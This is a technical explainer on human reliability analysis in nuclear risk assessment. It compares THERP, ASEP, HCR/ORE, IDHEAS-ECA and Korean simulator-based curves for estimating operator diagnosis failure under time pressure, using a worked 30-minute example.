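# Human reliability analysis: estimating operator error when time is short

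## What does a probability of operator error under time pressure mean?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of identifying what people may fail to do in a system and estimating how likely each failure is. It began in American weapons laboratories, matured in the nuclear power industry, and is now also used in aviation, railways, medicine and the process industries. An analysis produces one or more human error probabilities (HEPs). Each HEP is the probability of one particular failure, such as a control room crew not starting a backup pump before the reactor core overheats. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives a range from 1 in 100,000 for the most reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, with skilled actions mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

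People contribute to a large share of accidents, but estimates of that share vary widely. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quote 65 percent for commercial nuclear power. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, quote over 90 percent for the same industry. The gap probably depends largely on whether the figures include mistakes by designers and maintenance staff as well as operators. Such totals are a poor guide to how often a crew with 15 minutes to spare will miss a deadline. Estimating that requires a model of the particular situation.

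### What a risk assessment does with human actions

The model is usually a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines equipment failures and human failures into accident sequences and estimates how often each sequence occurs. It starts from a disturbance, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a machine or a person may succeed or fail. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of the disturbance multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path. Analysts can usually work out the probabilities for pumps and valves from engineering knowledge, but they use HRA to estimate the probability that an operator will fail.

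If a fault occurs once in a hundred years of operation and the automatic protection fails once in a hundred demands, damage occurs with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year when no operator intervenes. A crew that can still prevent the damage, with a failure probability of 0.02, reduces that frequency to 2 in a million per year. Analysts call this fiftyfold reduction the credit for the human action. If the crew's true failure probability were 0.2, the assessment would understate the risk tenfold, even if its hardware figures were accurate.

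Adhikari and colleagues object that this treats a person like any other component, such as a microchip or a load-bearing beam. They add that "error" is partly a social judgement, since an action that looked reasonable at the time may look like a blunder afterwards. Risk assessments avoid part of the second objection by defining a human failure event as a failure by people to achieve a stated result by a stated time, whether or not anyone is at fault. Under this definition, a crew that works sensibly but finishes two minutes late has still failed.

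The deadline is there because each branch in the model must be either a success or a failure, and the physics of the plant sets the time limit that separates them. Water boils away at some rate, so after a certain moment starting the pump no longer saves the core. The analyst therefore estimates the probability of an event such as "the crew fails to start the pump within 25 minutes of the alarm". Without the time limit, the probability would not be useful, since almost any crew would start the pump eventually. In the NRC's 2022 method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the analyst must also write down what counts as success, what follows from failure, which signals prompt the action and which procedures guide it. Two events that look alike may differ in any of these and so have quite different probabilities.

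### The timeline, and the 30-minute case

The standard timeline below appears in fire guidelines that the NRC (2012) published with the Electric Power Research Institute, the research organisation of the American electric utilities.

The time window for an action runs from the fault to the point of no return, after which the action no longer helps. The operators' cue to act comes some time after the fault, and may be an alarm, an instrument reading or a step in a procedure they are already working through. During diagnosis, the crew notices the cue, works out what is wrong and decides what to do. During execution, they carry out the decision, which includes walking to the equipment and any time spent collecting tools or putting on protective clothing.

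Everything on this line depends on the cue. If a fire has destroyed the instruments that would have prompted the action, the NRC guidelines allow no credit for it. Under IDHEAS-ECA, execution ends when the plant has reached the required condition, which can be long after someone has turned the switch. If success means cooling the reactor below a certain temperature, the hours of cooling count as part of execution.

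Three quantities follow:

- Time available is the time from the cue to the point of no return.
- Time required is the time people need for diagnosis and execution together. It varies from crew to crew.
- Time margin is time available minus time required, as a percentage of time required.

In an invented example, the 30-minute case, a fault will damage the plant after 30 minutes unless the crew acts. The crew receives and acknowledges the cue at minute 5. The median time for diagnosis is 6 minutes, and execution takes 10 minutes.

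| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The fault occurs |
| 5 | The cue arrives |
| 11 | The median crew completes its diagnosis |
| 20 | Last moment at which execution can begin and still succeed |
| 21 | The median crew completes execution |
| 30 | Damage |

The time available is 25 minutes. The median crew needs 16, so its time margin is 9 minutes, or about 56 percent of the time needed. Execution always takes 10 minutes, so a crew has at most 15 minutes for diagnosis.

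To turn a margin of 56 percent into a probability of failure, the analyst has to know what fraction of crews take more than 15 minutes over a diagnosis that has a median time of 6 minutes. The median alone can't give that fraction, because it doesn't show how long the slow crews take. The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for time required, a skewed curve with a long tail on the slow side, because most crews finish at around the same time and a few take far longer. Suppose that diagnosis times in the 30-minute case follow such a curve. If 95 percent of crews finish within 12 minutes, about 1.5 percent run out of time. If it takes 18 minutes for 95 percent to finish, about 8.5 percent run out of time. The probability of failure is almost six times as high in the second example, although the median and the margin are the same.

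Analysts often use a single figure for the time required, whether a mean, a maximum or a 95th percentile, drawn from walkthroughs, training records and interviews. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that a single figure can mask the risk from variation among crews and plant conditions. The time available is also uncertain, since it usually comes from a simulation of the plant. The NRC notes that using one fixed value for it underestimates the probability of running out of time.

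### Running out of time, and erring in a hurry

So far the crew has been slow but has made no mistakes. "Error under time pressure" also suggests that people who feel rushed do things wrong. Discussions often combine slowness with rushed mistakes, and the 30-minute case shows why they should be kept separate.

One crew might check every reading, reach the right diagnosis at minute 22 and complete the action at minute 32, too late to prevent damage to the plant even though it made no error. Another crew, anxious about the clock, might skip a reading and settle on the wrong procedure at minute 8, with 12 minutes still left to get the diagnosis right. Both crews produce the same human failure event, but a slower accident would have given the first crew enough time and might not have helped the second.

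IDHEAS-ECA gives each mechanism its own term. P_t is the probability that time required exceeds time available. P_c is the probability that people fail in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams, on the assumption that time is adequate. The overall probability is

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

If P_t is 0.015, as in the first version of the 30-minute case, and P_c is an illustrative 0.01, the result is just under 0.025.

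Time pressure enters this formula through P_c. "Time pressure and stress" is one of the method's twenty performance shaping factors, conditions that make an error more or less likely (the NRC calls them "performance-influencing factors"). It refers to the urgency people feel, which the NRC points out may not match the real situation. A crew can feel rushed with an hour to spare, and presumably a crew that does not know its deadline can work calmly past it. The fire guidelines similarly treat timing and "workload, pressure, and stress" as separate factors. They also allow analysts to judge that stress hardly matters, for example when the scenario is familiar, the procedures and training are very good, and crews normally finish well within the time available.

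In practice the two mechanisms affect each other, although the formula treats them as independent. A mistake uses up time, and a crew with time to spare can correct it. If the second crew sees a contradictory reading at minute 12, it may reach the right diagnosis by minute 20 and save the plant. A reading at minute 19 would probably come too late. The NRC therefore lets analysts count on such a recovery only if there is a way to recover, something signals the mistake, someone is assigned to watch for that signal, and the signal comes early enough. Extra time thus makes both kinds of failure less likely, and knowing which crews met the deadline is not enough to tell which kind of failure the others had.

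Methods differ in whether they count running out of time, errors made in haste, or both. A time-reliability correlation is a curve that gives the probability of no correct response as a function of elapsed or available time, so it most naturally represents running out of time. HEART and SPAR-H multiply a basic error rate when time is short. This is closer to a penalty for haste, though the multiplier may cover some of both. IDHEAS-ECA counts the two separately. According to Hunter, Pan and colleagues, the NRC has begun to use IDHEAS-ECA and is exploring a move to it from SPAR-H for assessing operating events and degraded plant conditions. An analyst who reads a probability off a curve and then adds a penalty for haste from another source may count the same shortage of time twice.

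### Median, mean and error factor

Nobody knows a human error probability exactly, and published values often come with a statement of how uncertain they are. The usual form is again a lognormal distribution, but here it describes an analyst's uncertainty about the probability, not the variation in diagnosis times among crews discussed above.

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The median and the error factor define a lognormal distribution. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and the error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. If the median is 0.01 and the error factor is 10, the analyst believes there is a 90 percent chance that the true value is between 0.001 and 0.1.

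The mean of such a distribution is higher than its median, because the long upper tail pulls it up. To find it, first convert the error factor into sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

sigma = ln(error factor) / 1.645

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the median and the 95th percentile of a normal distribution. Then

mean = median × exp(sigma² / 2).

| Error factor | Sigma | Mean divided by median | Mean for a median of 0.01 | 95th percentile for a median of 0.01 |
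|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 0.085 | 0.30 |

The difference between the median and the mean matters when an analyst moves a number from a table into a risk assessment. The expected frequency of an accident sequence is the product of the mean values along it, provided that the uncertainties are independent. Entering the median instead of the mean understates the human contribution by a factor of about 2.7 when the error factor is 10, and by a factor of more than eight when it is 30. At an error factor of 10, the mean is at about the 76th percentile, so an analyst who reports it thinks the true value is probably lower.

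The lognormal distribution also has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A median of 0.1 with an error factor of 10 puts the 95th percentile at 1, so 5 percent of the distribution lies above 1. For actions with very little time, where failure is likely, the analyst has to truncate the distribution at 1 or choose another one.

### Where the practice came from

Kelly and Boring date the first human reliability analysis to the 1950s, when Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. The psychologist Alan Swain joined Sandia in 1961 and presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium in November 1962. Boring calls THERP the first formal method in the field. Swain and his colleagues spent much of the 1960s collecting error rates, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly.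 The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 extended this work to nuclear power, using THERP for the human part of its assessment of accident risks at American commercial reactors.

The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the partial meltdown to operator error and unclear signals on the control panel. The operators knew how to work the controls, but they misunderstood the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed. After the accident, analysts could hardly limit their work to skipped steps and wrong switches, and the probability of a failed diagnosis became a central concern. Time-reliability correlations came into use in the 1980s, and the refined version of THERP, published as a handbook in 1983, became a cornerstone of the NRC's work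 on plant safety.

Other industries adapted the approach. Boring mentions offshore oil, cars and air traffic control, and Adhikari and colleagues worked through cases from railways and drinking water. The number of methods also grew, and Boring cites a 2009 count of 39 by Bell and Holroyd. The supply of data did not grow as fast. Swain told Boring that he had expected many more changes to the numbers in his handbook, and that he was disappointed that the research behind them had not been done.

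## How does THERP turn minutes into a probability of failed diagnosis?

THERP treats most human failures as slips in a list of steps. The analyst estimates their probabilities from tables of error rates, and the time available hardly affects the estimate. For diagnosis, the analyst instead uses a curve to find the probability that a control room crew fails to work out what is wrong, based mainly on how many minutes the crew has. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published both the tables and the curves in 1983, in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

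### From a procedure to an event tree

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) applies the method to a small leak of reactor coolant. The analyst visits the plant and questions operators about each step until he could more or less perform the task himself. He then divides the procedure into units that an operator would see as single tasks. For each unit, he lists the likely errors of omission (leaving something out) and commission (doing it wrongly).

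The list of possible errors depends on small details of the plant. One step requires the operator to throttle four injection valves. Operators treat this as one task, so anyone who forgets it forgets all four valves. Coloured tape marks off the group on the panel, but a similar switch sits next to the last of the four, so Bell and Swain include the error of throttling three of the valves and the neighbouring control. Nothing in the ventilation room shows which switches belong together, so they add a separate selection error for each of four switches. The control room part of the example has 27 possible errors. Analysts seldom consider acts that the procedure does not call for.

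Each error then becomes a fork in an event tree, with success on the left and failure on the right. Kelly and Boring give a small example with numbers. A crew must restore signal power, restore control power and close at least one of two valves. The error probability is 0.01 for each of the power supplies and for the first valve, and 0.5 for the second valve. The high value for the second valve presumably reflects dependence, since a crew that has failed to close one valve is likely to fail with the other. The crew fails as a whole with a probability of about

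0.01 + 0.01 + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.025.

The handbook's tables mostly assume a plant in normal operation, staff with at least six months on the job, and a level of stress that does not impair their work. For an accident, the analyst multiplies the table values by a factor of up to 10, depending on stress, the type of task and the operator's experience. If the factor is 5, each 0.01 in the example becomes 0.05 and the total rises to about 0.12. The analyst also raises the probability of an error that depends on an earlier one.

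The analyst accounts for recovery last. A second operator may notice the mistake, or an alarm may reveal it, and either possibility lowers the total failure probability. Bell and Swain leave this step to the end to save work, because the analyst can drop a sequence that contributes little to the risk even without recovery.

### The diagnosis curves

This bookkeeping works when someone can write down the steps in advance. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's error rates are for rule-based actions, and that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision. For those errors, they refer the reader to the handbook's new diagnosis models.

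THERP's curves give the probability that the crew as a whole has not reached the right diagnosis a given number of minutes after a compelling signal that something is wrong. The handbook has a deliberately pessimistic screening curve, which helps analysts decide which failures deserve closer study, and a nominal curve for that study.

| Minutes after the signal | Screening: median | Screening: error factor | Nominal: median | Nominal: error factor |
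|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 30 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.00001 | 30 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes the nominal values fit a simple formula, where T is the time for diagnosis in minutes:

P = 10^(−T/10).

Each extra minute therefore cuts the probability of failure by about a fifth. The benefit shrinks after half an hour. The next 30 minutes reduce the probability tenfold, and the whole of the following day reduces it tenfold again.

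The nominal values in the table apply to a single abnormal event. If the signs of a second event appear at about the same time, the handbook shifts the curve for that event 10 minutes later, because the crew is expected to deal with one problem before the other. A crew with 20 minutes then has a 0.1 chance of failing to diagnose the second event, compared with 0.01 for the first.

The analyst can also use the upper or lower bound instead of the median. The handbook recommends the upper bound if training does not cover the event, or if operators have not practised it since their initial training. It allows the lower bound for a well-known type of accident that crews rehearse in the simulator, provided interviews show that all the operators recognise the pattern. With an error factor of 10, the upper bound is 100 times the lower.

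### Fifteen minutes in the 30-minute case

The crew in the 30-minute case has 15 minutes for diagnosis. The formula gives a median failure probability of 0.032, and a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes gives 0.026, so 0.03 is a reasonable estimate. The bounds are roughly 0.003 and 0.3, and the mean, which the risk assessment should use, is about 0.08. The analyst must also add the probability that the crew diagnoses the problem correctly but then fails to carry out the response.

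An error of five minutes in the time estimate makes a large difference:

| Minutes for diagnosis | Screening median | Nominal median | Nominal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The five minutes could be lost in several ways. The cue might arrive at minute 10 instead of minute 5, execution might take 15 minutes, or the damage might occur at minute 25 when the plant simulation predicted minute 30. Each of these would leave 10 minutes for diagnosis and make the estimated probability of failure about three times as high.

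Overestimates and underestimates of the available time do not cancel out. Suppose the analyst thinks the crew is equally likely to have 10 minutes or 20. The curve gives 0.1 for 10 minutes and 0.01 for 20, an average of 0.055, but it gives only 0.03 for the average time of 15 minutes. The curve is so steep that the 10-minute case accounts for most of the average probability, so using the average time understates the chance of failure even if that time is correct on average.

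The calculation does not use the median diagnosis time of 6 minutes, so THERP would still give a failure probability of 3 percent if the typical crew needed 3 minutes or 12. Its result falls only by coincidence between the 1.5 and 8.5 percent obtained earlier from two lognormal spreads with the 6-minute median.

### Where the numbers came from

*Post Event Human Decision Errors*, a 1982 Brookhaven National Laboratory report by Hall, Fragola and Wreathall, had already tied diagnosis to time. Its operator action tree starts after an accident has begun and branches according to whether operators notice the signals, diagnose the problem and carry out the response. A time-reliability correlation gives the probability that they fail in the thinking part. To find the thinking time, the analyst subtracts the time needed to act from the time available, as in the 30-minute case.

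The handbook's curves rest on a consensus of specialists about how fast that probability should fall. Nobody had counted failed diagnoses in real or simulated accidents and fitted a line to them. The values also look like the product of consensus, since they are whole powers of ten at round numbers of minutes. Observation could hardly have supplied the lower end of the curve, because it would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that crews fail less than once in a thousand times.

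When the NRC circulated the finished handbook in 1984, its director of research, Minogue, wrote in *Research Information Letter No. 140* that the error probabilities were "primarily derived data". Some were extrapolated from weapons development, the space programme or oil refining, and others were the authors' best judgement. He recommended the handbook as very useful but warned that using it could lead people to assume the estimates were more precise than they were.

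The error factors do not solve this problem because, according to Bell and Swain, the handbook's bounds are also subjective judgements and should not be read as statistical confidence limits. An error factor of 10 on the diagnosis curve reflects how unsure the specialists felt. If they were all wrong in the same direction, the true value could easily lie outside the bounds.

The handbook's reviewers probably did not test the diagnosis curves in their final form. Minogue lists an exercise in which 29 specialists solved problems with the draft, a formal review by 13 Europeans and informal comments from about 60 others. These reviewers worked from the draft of October 1980, and Bell and Swain still described the diagnosis models as new in 1983.

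### What ASEP simplified

A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work, and Bell and Swain wanted a human factors specialist to do it. In 1987 Swain published a shorter version, known as ASEP, for the NRC's Accident Sequence Evaluation Program. Kelly and Boring describe it as an easy-to-use simplification, with one set of tables for errors made before an accident and another for errors made after it. Each set has screening and nominal values. The analyst picks a value for a broad class of action instead of looking up every switch and dial. ASEP keeps the diagnosis curves more or less as they were.

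ASEP's supporters say that its simplification should make a quick analysis give a higher probability of failure than a full THERP analysis. This is plausible for execution, where Swain could set the broad values high. For diagnosis, both methods use the same nominal curve, so ASEP adds little or no safety margin. The screening curve does add a margin, giving 0.22 at 15 minutes, about seven times the nominal value.

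But the nominal estimate also rests on judgement, so a screening value seven times higher can still be too low for a real crew. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues at Pacific Northwest Laboratory later used operators' simulator examinations to make a limited assessment of ASEP's conservatism, but only for actions that follow the diagnosis.

The NRC's later good practices also cast some doubt on the screening curve. By Kelly and Boring's summary, no single screening value for an action taken after an accident begins should be below 0.1. The handbook's curve reaches 0.1 at 20 minutes and 0.01 at 30. An analyst who relied on it could therefore drop an action from further study using a probability ten times lower than the NRC now considers prudent.

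### Does elapsed time stand in for difficulty?

For a given number of minutes, the curves give the same probability of failed diagnosis whether the problem is easy or hard. In the 30-minute case, THERP's nominal curve gives a 3 percent chance that a crew needs more than 15 minutes. But that chance could vary widely with the difficulty of the problem. Under the narrower of the two lognormal spreads, in which 95 percent of crews finish within twice the median time, it is less than 1 in 10,000 if the median is 3 minutes and about 30 percent if the median is 12.

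Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, describe a model that represents difficulty explicitly. In earlier simulations of reactor accidents, their project had set the typical time for an action at 5 minutes for nominal complexity, 15 for moderate and 45 for high. These figures are also rough assignments, but they make a hard problem take longer, whereas an analyst using THERP has to express the same difficulty by moving up or down within the uncertainty bounds.

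A more serious objection is that some failures have little to do with speed. If a gauge is stuck at a normal reading, a crew may settle on the wrong explanation and become more confident in it as time passes. More minutes do not repair the gauge. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the displays mislead the crew beyond recovery in 1 accident out of 100. The probability of failure is then

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × (the value from the curve).

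At 15 minutes this makes little difference, raising the probability from 0.03 to about 0.04. At 60 minutes the curve alone gives 0.0001, but the true figure is just over 0.01, a hundred times as high. The objection therefore matters most at longer times, where the curve gives the lowest probabilities. Kelly and Boring also warn that time-reliability techniques are not a way to discover errors of commission, such as shutting off a pump that the plant needs.

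Defenders of the curve can reasonably reply that more time brings new readings and more people, and that the procedures have the crew recheck important measurements. The handbook assumes that a shift supervisor has joined the operators within 5 minutes and a technical adviser within 15. The curve is also meant for trained crews with written procedures, for whom diagnosis often means moving from one procedure to the right next one. In an exercise in Kelly and Boring's course, a correct diagnosis means that when a radiation alarm sounds outside the reactor containment, the operators go from the general emergency procedure to the one for a leak outside containment. If the event is unfamiliar, the analyst can use the curve's upper bound.

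That reply works fairly well for ordinary accidents in which the instruments read correctly, but less well for the stuck gauge. The upper bound at 60 minutes is 0.003, only about a third of the probability in the example. The adjustments help with difficulties that analysts foresee, but an analyst would have to suspect the gauge before choosing the upper bound, and could then put the failure into the model directly.

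### The curve in current use

The handbook's curve is still used, although other researchers have since built replacements from simulator data. K-HRA, the standard method for risk assessments of Korean nuclear plants, takes the probability of a failed diagnosis from the THERP curve and multiplies it by performance shaping factors (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*).

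Kim and colleagues applied K-HRA and IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's newer method, to the same 26 operator actions at a French-designed reactor in Korea. One action, switching a power supply to its alternate source, appears in two versions labelled one hour and two hours, apparently for the time allowed. From the one-hour to the two-hour version, the failure probability falls nearly sixfold in K-HRA, from 0.047 to 0.0082, but only from 0.00038 to 0.00032 in IDHEAS-ECA. These totals include execution, so the diagnosis curve may not account for the whole difference, but they are consistent with K-HRA giving time a large weight.

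K-HRA also gives the same probability, 0.00941, for seven of the 26 actions, including starting safety injection and tripping (shutting down) the reactor. The IDHEAS-ECA values for those seven range from 0.00054 to 0.033, a factor of about 60. The highest is for tripping the reactor. Kim and colleagues explain that operators may hesitate to do this because an unnecessary shutdown is very expensive. That reluctance could persist however many minutes the crew has, and a curve based on time doesn't naturally account for it.

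The comparison includes no observed failures, so it does not prove that the newer figures are better. K-HRA gives the higher failure probability for most of the 26 actions, in one case by a factor of more than 120. Kim and colleagues recommend using more than one method as a cross-check. They add that a regulator who reviews a utility's risk assessment with the utility's own method gives up some independence.

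## Can measured response times replace expert judgment?

THERP's diagnosis curve is based on expert judgement and does not account for how long a typical crew needs. Timing crews in a training simulator could fix both problems. According to *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology. Part II* (Moieni, Spurgin and Singh, 1994), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) started a research programme on human reliability in 1982. In 1984, Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic produced the human cognitive reliability (HCR) model for EPRI.

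### Time in multiples of the median

The HCR model measures time in multiples of the median response time, so one curve can cover both tasks that take seconds and tasks that take half an hour. In the 30-minute case, the crew has 15 minutes for a diagnosis that takes a median of 6 minutes, so the available time is 2.5 times the median.

Hannaman and colleagues drew three curves, for three kinds of behaviour that the engineer Jens Rasmussen had distinguished. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic. Rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of the plant, because no rule fits. Each curve is a Weibull function, a form that engineers often use for times to failure:

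P = exp{−[(T/M − B) / A]^C}

T is the time available for the response, M is the median response time, and A, B and C depend on the kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | A | B | C | P in the 30-minute case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The analyst chooses the row, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of nearly 50. A well-rehearsed emergency procedure could reasonably go in either of the first two rows.

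The analyst also adjusts the median response time for the operators' experience, their stress and the quality of the control panel. In Hannaman's example, a crew must shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic shutdown has failed. The unadjusted median is 25 seconds, and the stress of a potential emergency raises it by 28 percent, to 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds, and the skill-based curve gives a failure probability of 0.003. Without the stress adjustment, the probability would be less than 0.0002. The result is very sensitive to the median, which could come from an interview or an expert's guess.

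### Timing crews at eight plants

EPRI tested the model in the Operator Reliability Experiments, which Spurgin and others reported in 1990. According to a summary by Boring and colleagues, researchers observed several crews at each of eight plants. They used 14 scenarios across the four plants with pressurised water reactors and 16 across the four with boiling water reactors. They repeated some scenarios at more than one plant and recorded how long each crew took over each required action.

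Median response times ranged from seconds to most of an hour. Crews at pressurised water reactors took about 16 seconds to shut down the reactor by hand when the automatic shutdown had failed. Isolating a steam generator with a ruptured tube took them about 500 seconds on average, but the medians for that task ranged from 220 to 1,021 seconds.

The division into skill, rule and knowledge did not survive the experiments. In HCR/ORE, the method that EPRI issued in 1992, the analyst sorts actions by the type of cue, and a single lognormal formula replaces the three Weibull curves:

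P(no response by T) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/M) / sigma)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Sigma measures how widely crews' response times vary. If sigma is 0.5, about one crew in six takes more than 1.65 times the median time.

For the 30-minute case, ln(15/6) is 0.92. A sigma of 0.3 puts the deadline three standard deviations above the median, so the probability of no response is about 0.001. The probability rises to about 0.03 with a sigma of 0.5, which happens to match THERP's median, and to about 0.13 with a sigma of 0.8.

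The experiments supplied average sigmas for three types of cue. The table applies each of them to the 30-minute case.

| What prompts the action | Sigma, boiling water | P | Sigma, pressurised water | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm or a changed reading | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| A reading has passed a limit, so the crew must act | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.008 |
| The crew must act before a reading reaches a limit | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

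Differences in strategy probably explain part of the large sigmas in the last row. In 2006 the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* gave the example of crews that must inject a neutron-absorbing liquid before a pool of water reaches 43°C. Some do it as soon as they can, and others wait until the pool is nearly that hot. Both follow the procedure, but the formula treats a deliberate wait the same as a delay by a crew that can't find the answer, although the risks are different.

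Sigma also varies a lot within each type of cue, which the averages don't show. For alarms at pressurised water reactors, Boring and colleagues give 5th and 95th percentiles for sigma of 0.26 and 0.88. In the 30-minute case, these correspond to probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.15. An analyst who knows the type of cue but has no times for the particular action is therefore left with a range that spans a factor of about 700.

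Borrowing a median from another plant is just as risky. If the 6-minute median could be wrong by as much as the steam generator medians differed from their average, the true median might be anything from 2.6 to 12.3 minutes. At a sigma of 0.57, the probability of failure would then range from 0.001 to 0.36.

### Beyond the slowest crew

The failures that matter are the very slow responses, and a sample may contain none of them. Suppose an analyst times 12 crews on the diagnosis in the 30-minute case and finds a sigma of 0.5. On average, fewer than one of the 12 would take longer than 15 minutes. Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval for sigma of about 0.35 to 0.85, and so a probability of failure between 0.005 and 0.14, even assuming that the median is exactly 6 minutes and the lognormal shape is right.

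The shape of the response-time curve matters more as the time available increases. HCR's rule-based Weibull curve and a lognormal curve with a sigma of 0.59 both give a probability of 0.06 that the crew has not responded by 15 minutes. At 60 minutes, the Weibull curve gives 0.000007 and the lognormal curve gives 0.00005. Nobody could run enough crews through a simulator to find out which estimate is more accurate.

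EPRI's researchers reported that a lognormal distribution fitted their response-time data reasonably well. The NRC did not dispute this but pointed out that the data were proprietary, so outsiders could not check a claim on which every result of the method depends. Even a good fit would mainly be evidence about the middle of the distribution.

The standard screening curve in EPRI's guidance is conservative in the tail. It never goes below 0.01, which it reaches when the crew has ten times the median time, while the main formula, with a sigma of 0.57, gives about 0.00003 at that point. But a second screening option allows values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 for well-practised actions with clear indications, and the NRC considered these optimistic for a first pass.

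### Where judgement returns

HCR/ORE works best when an analyst can put several crews from the plant through several versions of the accident. The NRC doubted that many analysts would do this. It expected them to apply results from a few runs to a wide range of conditions, which would make a method meant to be specific to each plant generic in practice.

The alternative is to ask the operators. EPRI accepts in its guidance that crews are unlikely to know how long they would take, except for a few prompt actions. It suggests asking them at what instrument reading they would act, then using a plant simulation to convert that reading into a time. The NRC objected that other features of the accident also affect when a crew acts, and that the guidance did little to keep bias out of the operators' answers. Asking operators brings expert judgement back into the calculation, although the result still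 comes from a formula backed by experiments.

The error probabilities for execution, which the time curve does not cover, also depend on judgement. They come from older simulator records and range from 0.01 to 0.03. Because the crews in those records had less training and simulator practice than later crews, EPRI recommended dividing the probabilities by five, unless poor labelling or a similar problem made errors more likely. The correction is plausible, but the factor of five was not measured.

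### New curves for digital control rooms

Korean researchers revisited the problem because THERP's curve dates from control rooms with dials and paper procedures, while their newer plants have computer screens. Jung and Lee (2019), in *Simulator-based Time Reliability Curve for HRA of Digitalized Main Control Room*, took diagnosis times from regular training sessions at one such plant. They used HuREX, a Korean framework for extracting error rates and performance times from simulator records. Twelve crews worked through eight scenarios with 18 abnormal or emergency events and yielded 125 diagnosis times.

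Jung and Lee sorted the times from fastest to slowest and assigned the i-th of n times the probability

P(response takes longer than tᵢ) = 1 − i/(n + 1).

This method needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it cannot produce a probability lower than 1/126, or about 0.008. The 125 times also came from only 12 crews, so one slow crew could contribute about ten slow times.

The new curve lies between THERP's median and upper bound from 1 to 10 minutes, and close to the median after that. This is a respectable result for THERP's curve, which was based largely on judgement, but the comparison does not test the curve at the long times where its probabilities fall far below 0.008.

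The pooled curve combines two groups of events that differ. Emergencies took 9.1 minutes to diagnose on average and lesser abnormal events took 4.6, but the standard deviation was just under 3 minutes for both. If the times are lognormal, the sigmas are roughly 0.31 for emergencies and 0.56 for the others. With a median of 6 minutes, the emergency sigma gives a failure probability of about 0.002 in the 30-minute case, and the other sigma gives about 0.05. Jung and Lee attribute the consistency in emergencies to the more formal procedures that crews follow after a reactor shutdown. Formal procedures may therefore slow the typical crew but reduce the number of very slow ones.

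Jung, Kim and Park have since published a curve for plants with up-to-date interfaces (*A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability*, 2024).

In *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the country's regulator, counted errors instead of measuring times. They started with THERP's curve and revised it by Bayesian inference, which combines a prior estimate with new observations. The observations covered 18 human failure events, seven from nine Korean crews and the rest from 14 crews at the Halden laboratory in Norway. The revised curve is lower than THERP's below 10 minutes, higher between 10 and 30, and similar or slightly lower after that. At 15 minutes it gives a diagnosis error probability of about 0.04.

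The two Korean studies thus move THERP's curve in opposite directions below 10 minutes. The revised curve has little support in that range because only two of the 18 events allowed less than 10 minutes.

### Late crews and wrong crews

The table below pairs events from the 2018 study that allowed the same time for diagnosis.

| Minutes available | Crews that failed, first event | Crews that failed, second event | Revised curve |
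|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0.00007 |

Kim and colleagues intended the curve to describe nominal conditions, and they estimated separate weightings for stress, training, teamwork and other factors. All nine crews failed for some reason other than lack of time, and these weightings are much too small to explain the failures. The largest, 8.86, would raise the curve's figure for 100 minutes only from 0.00007 to 0.0006.

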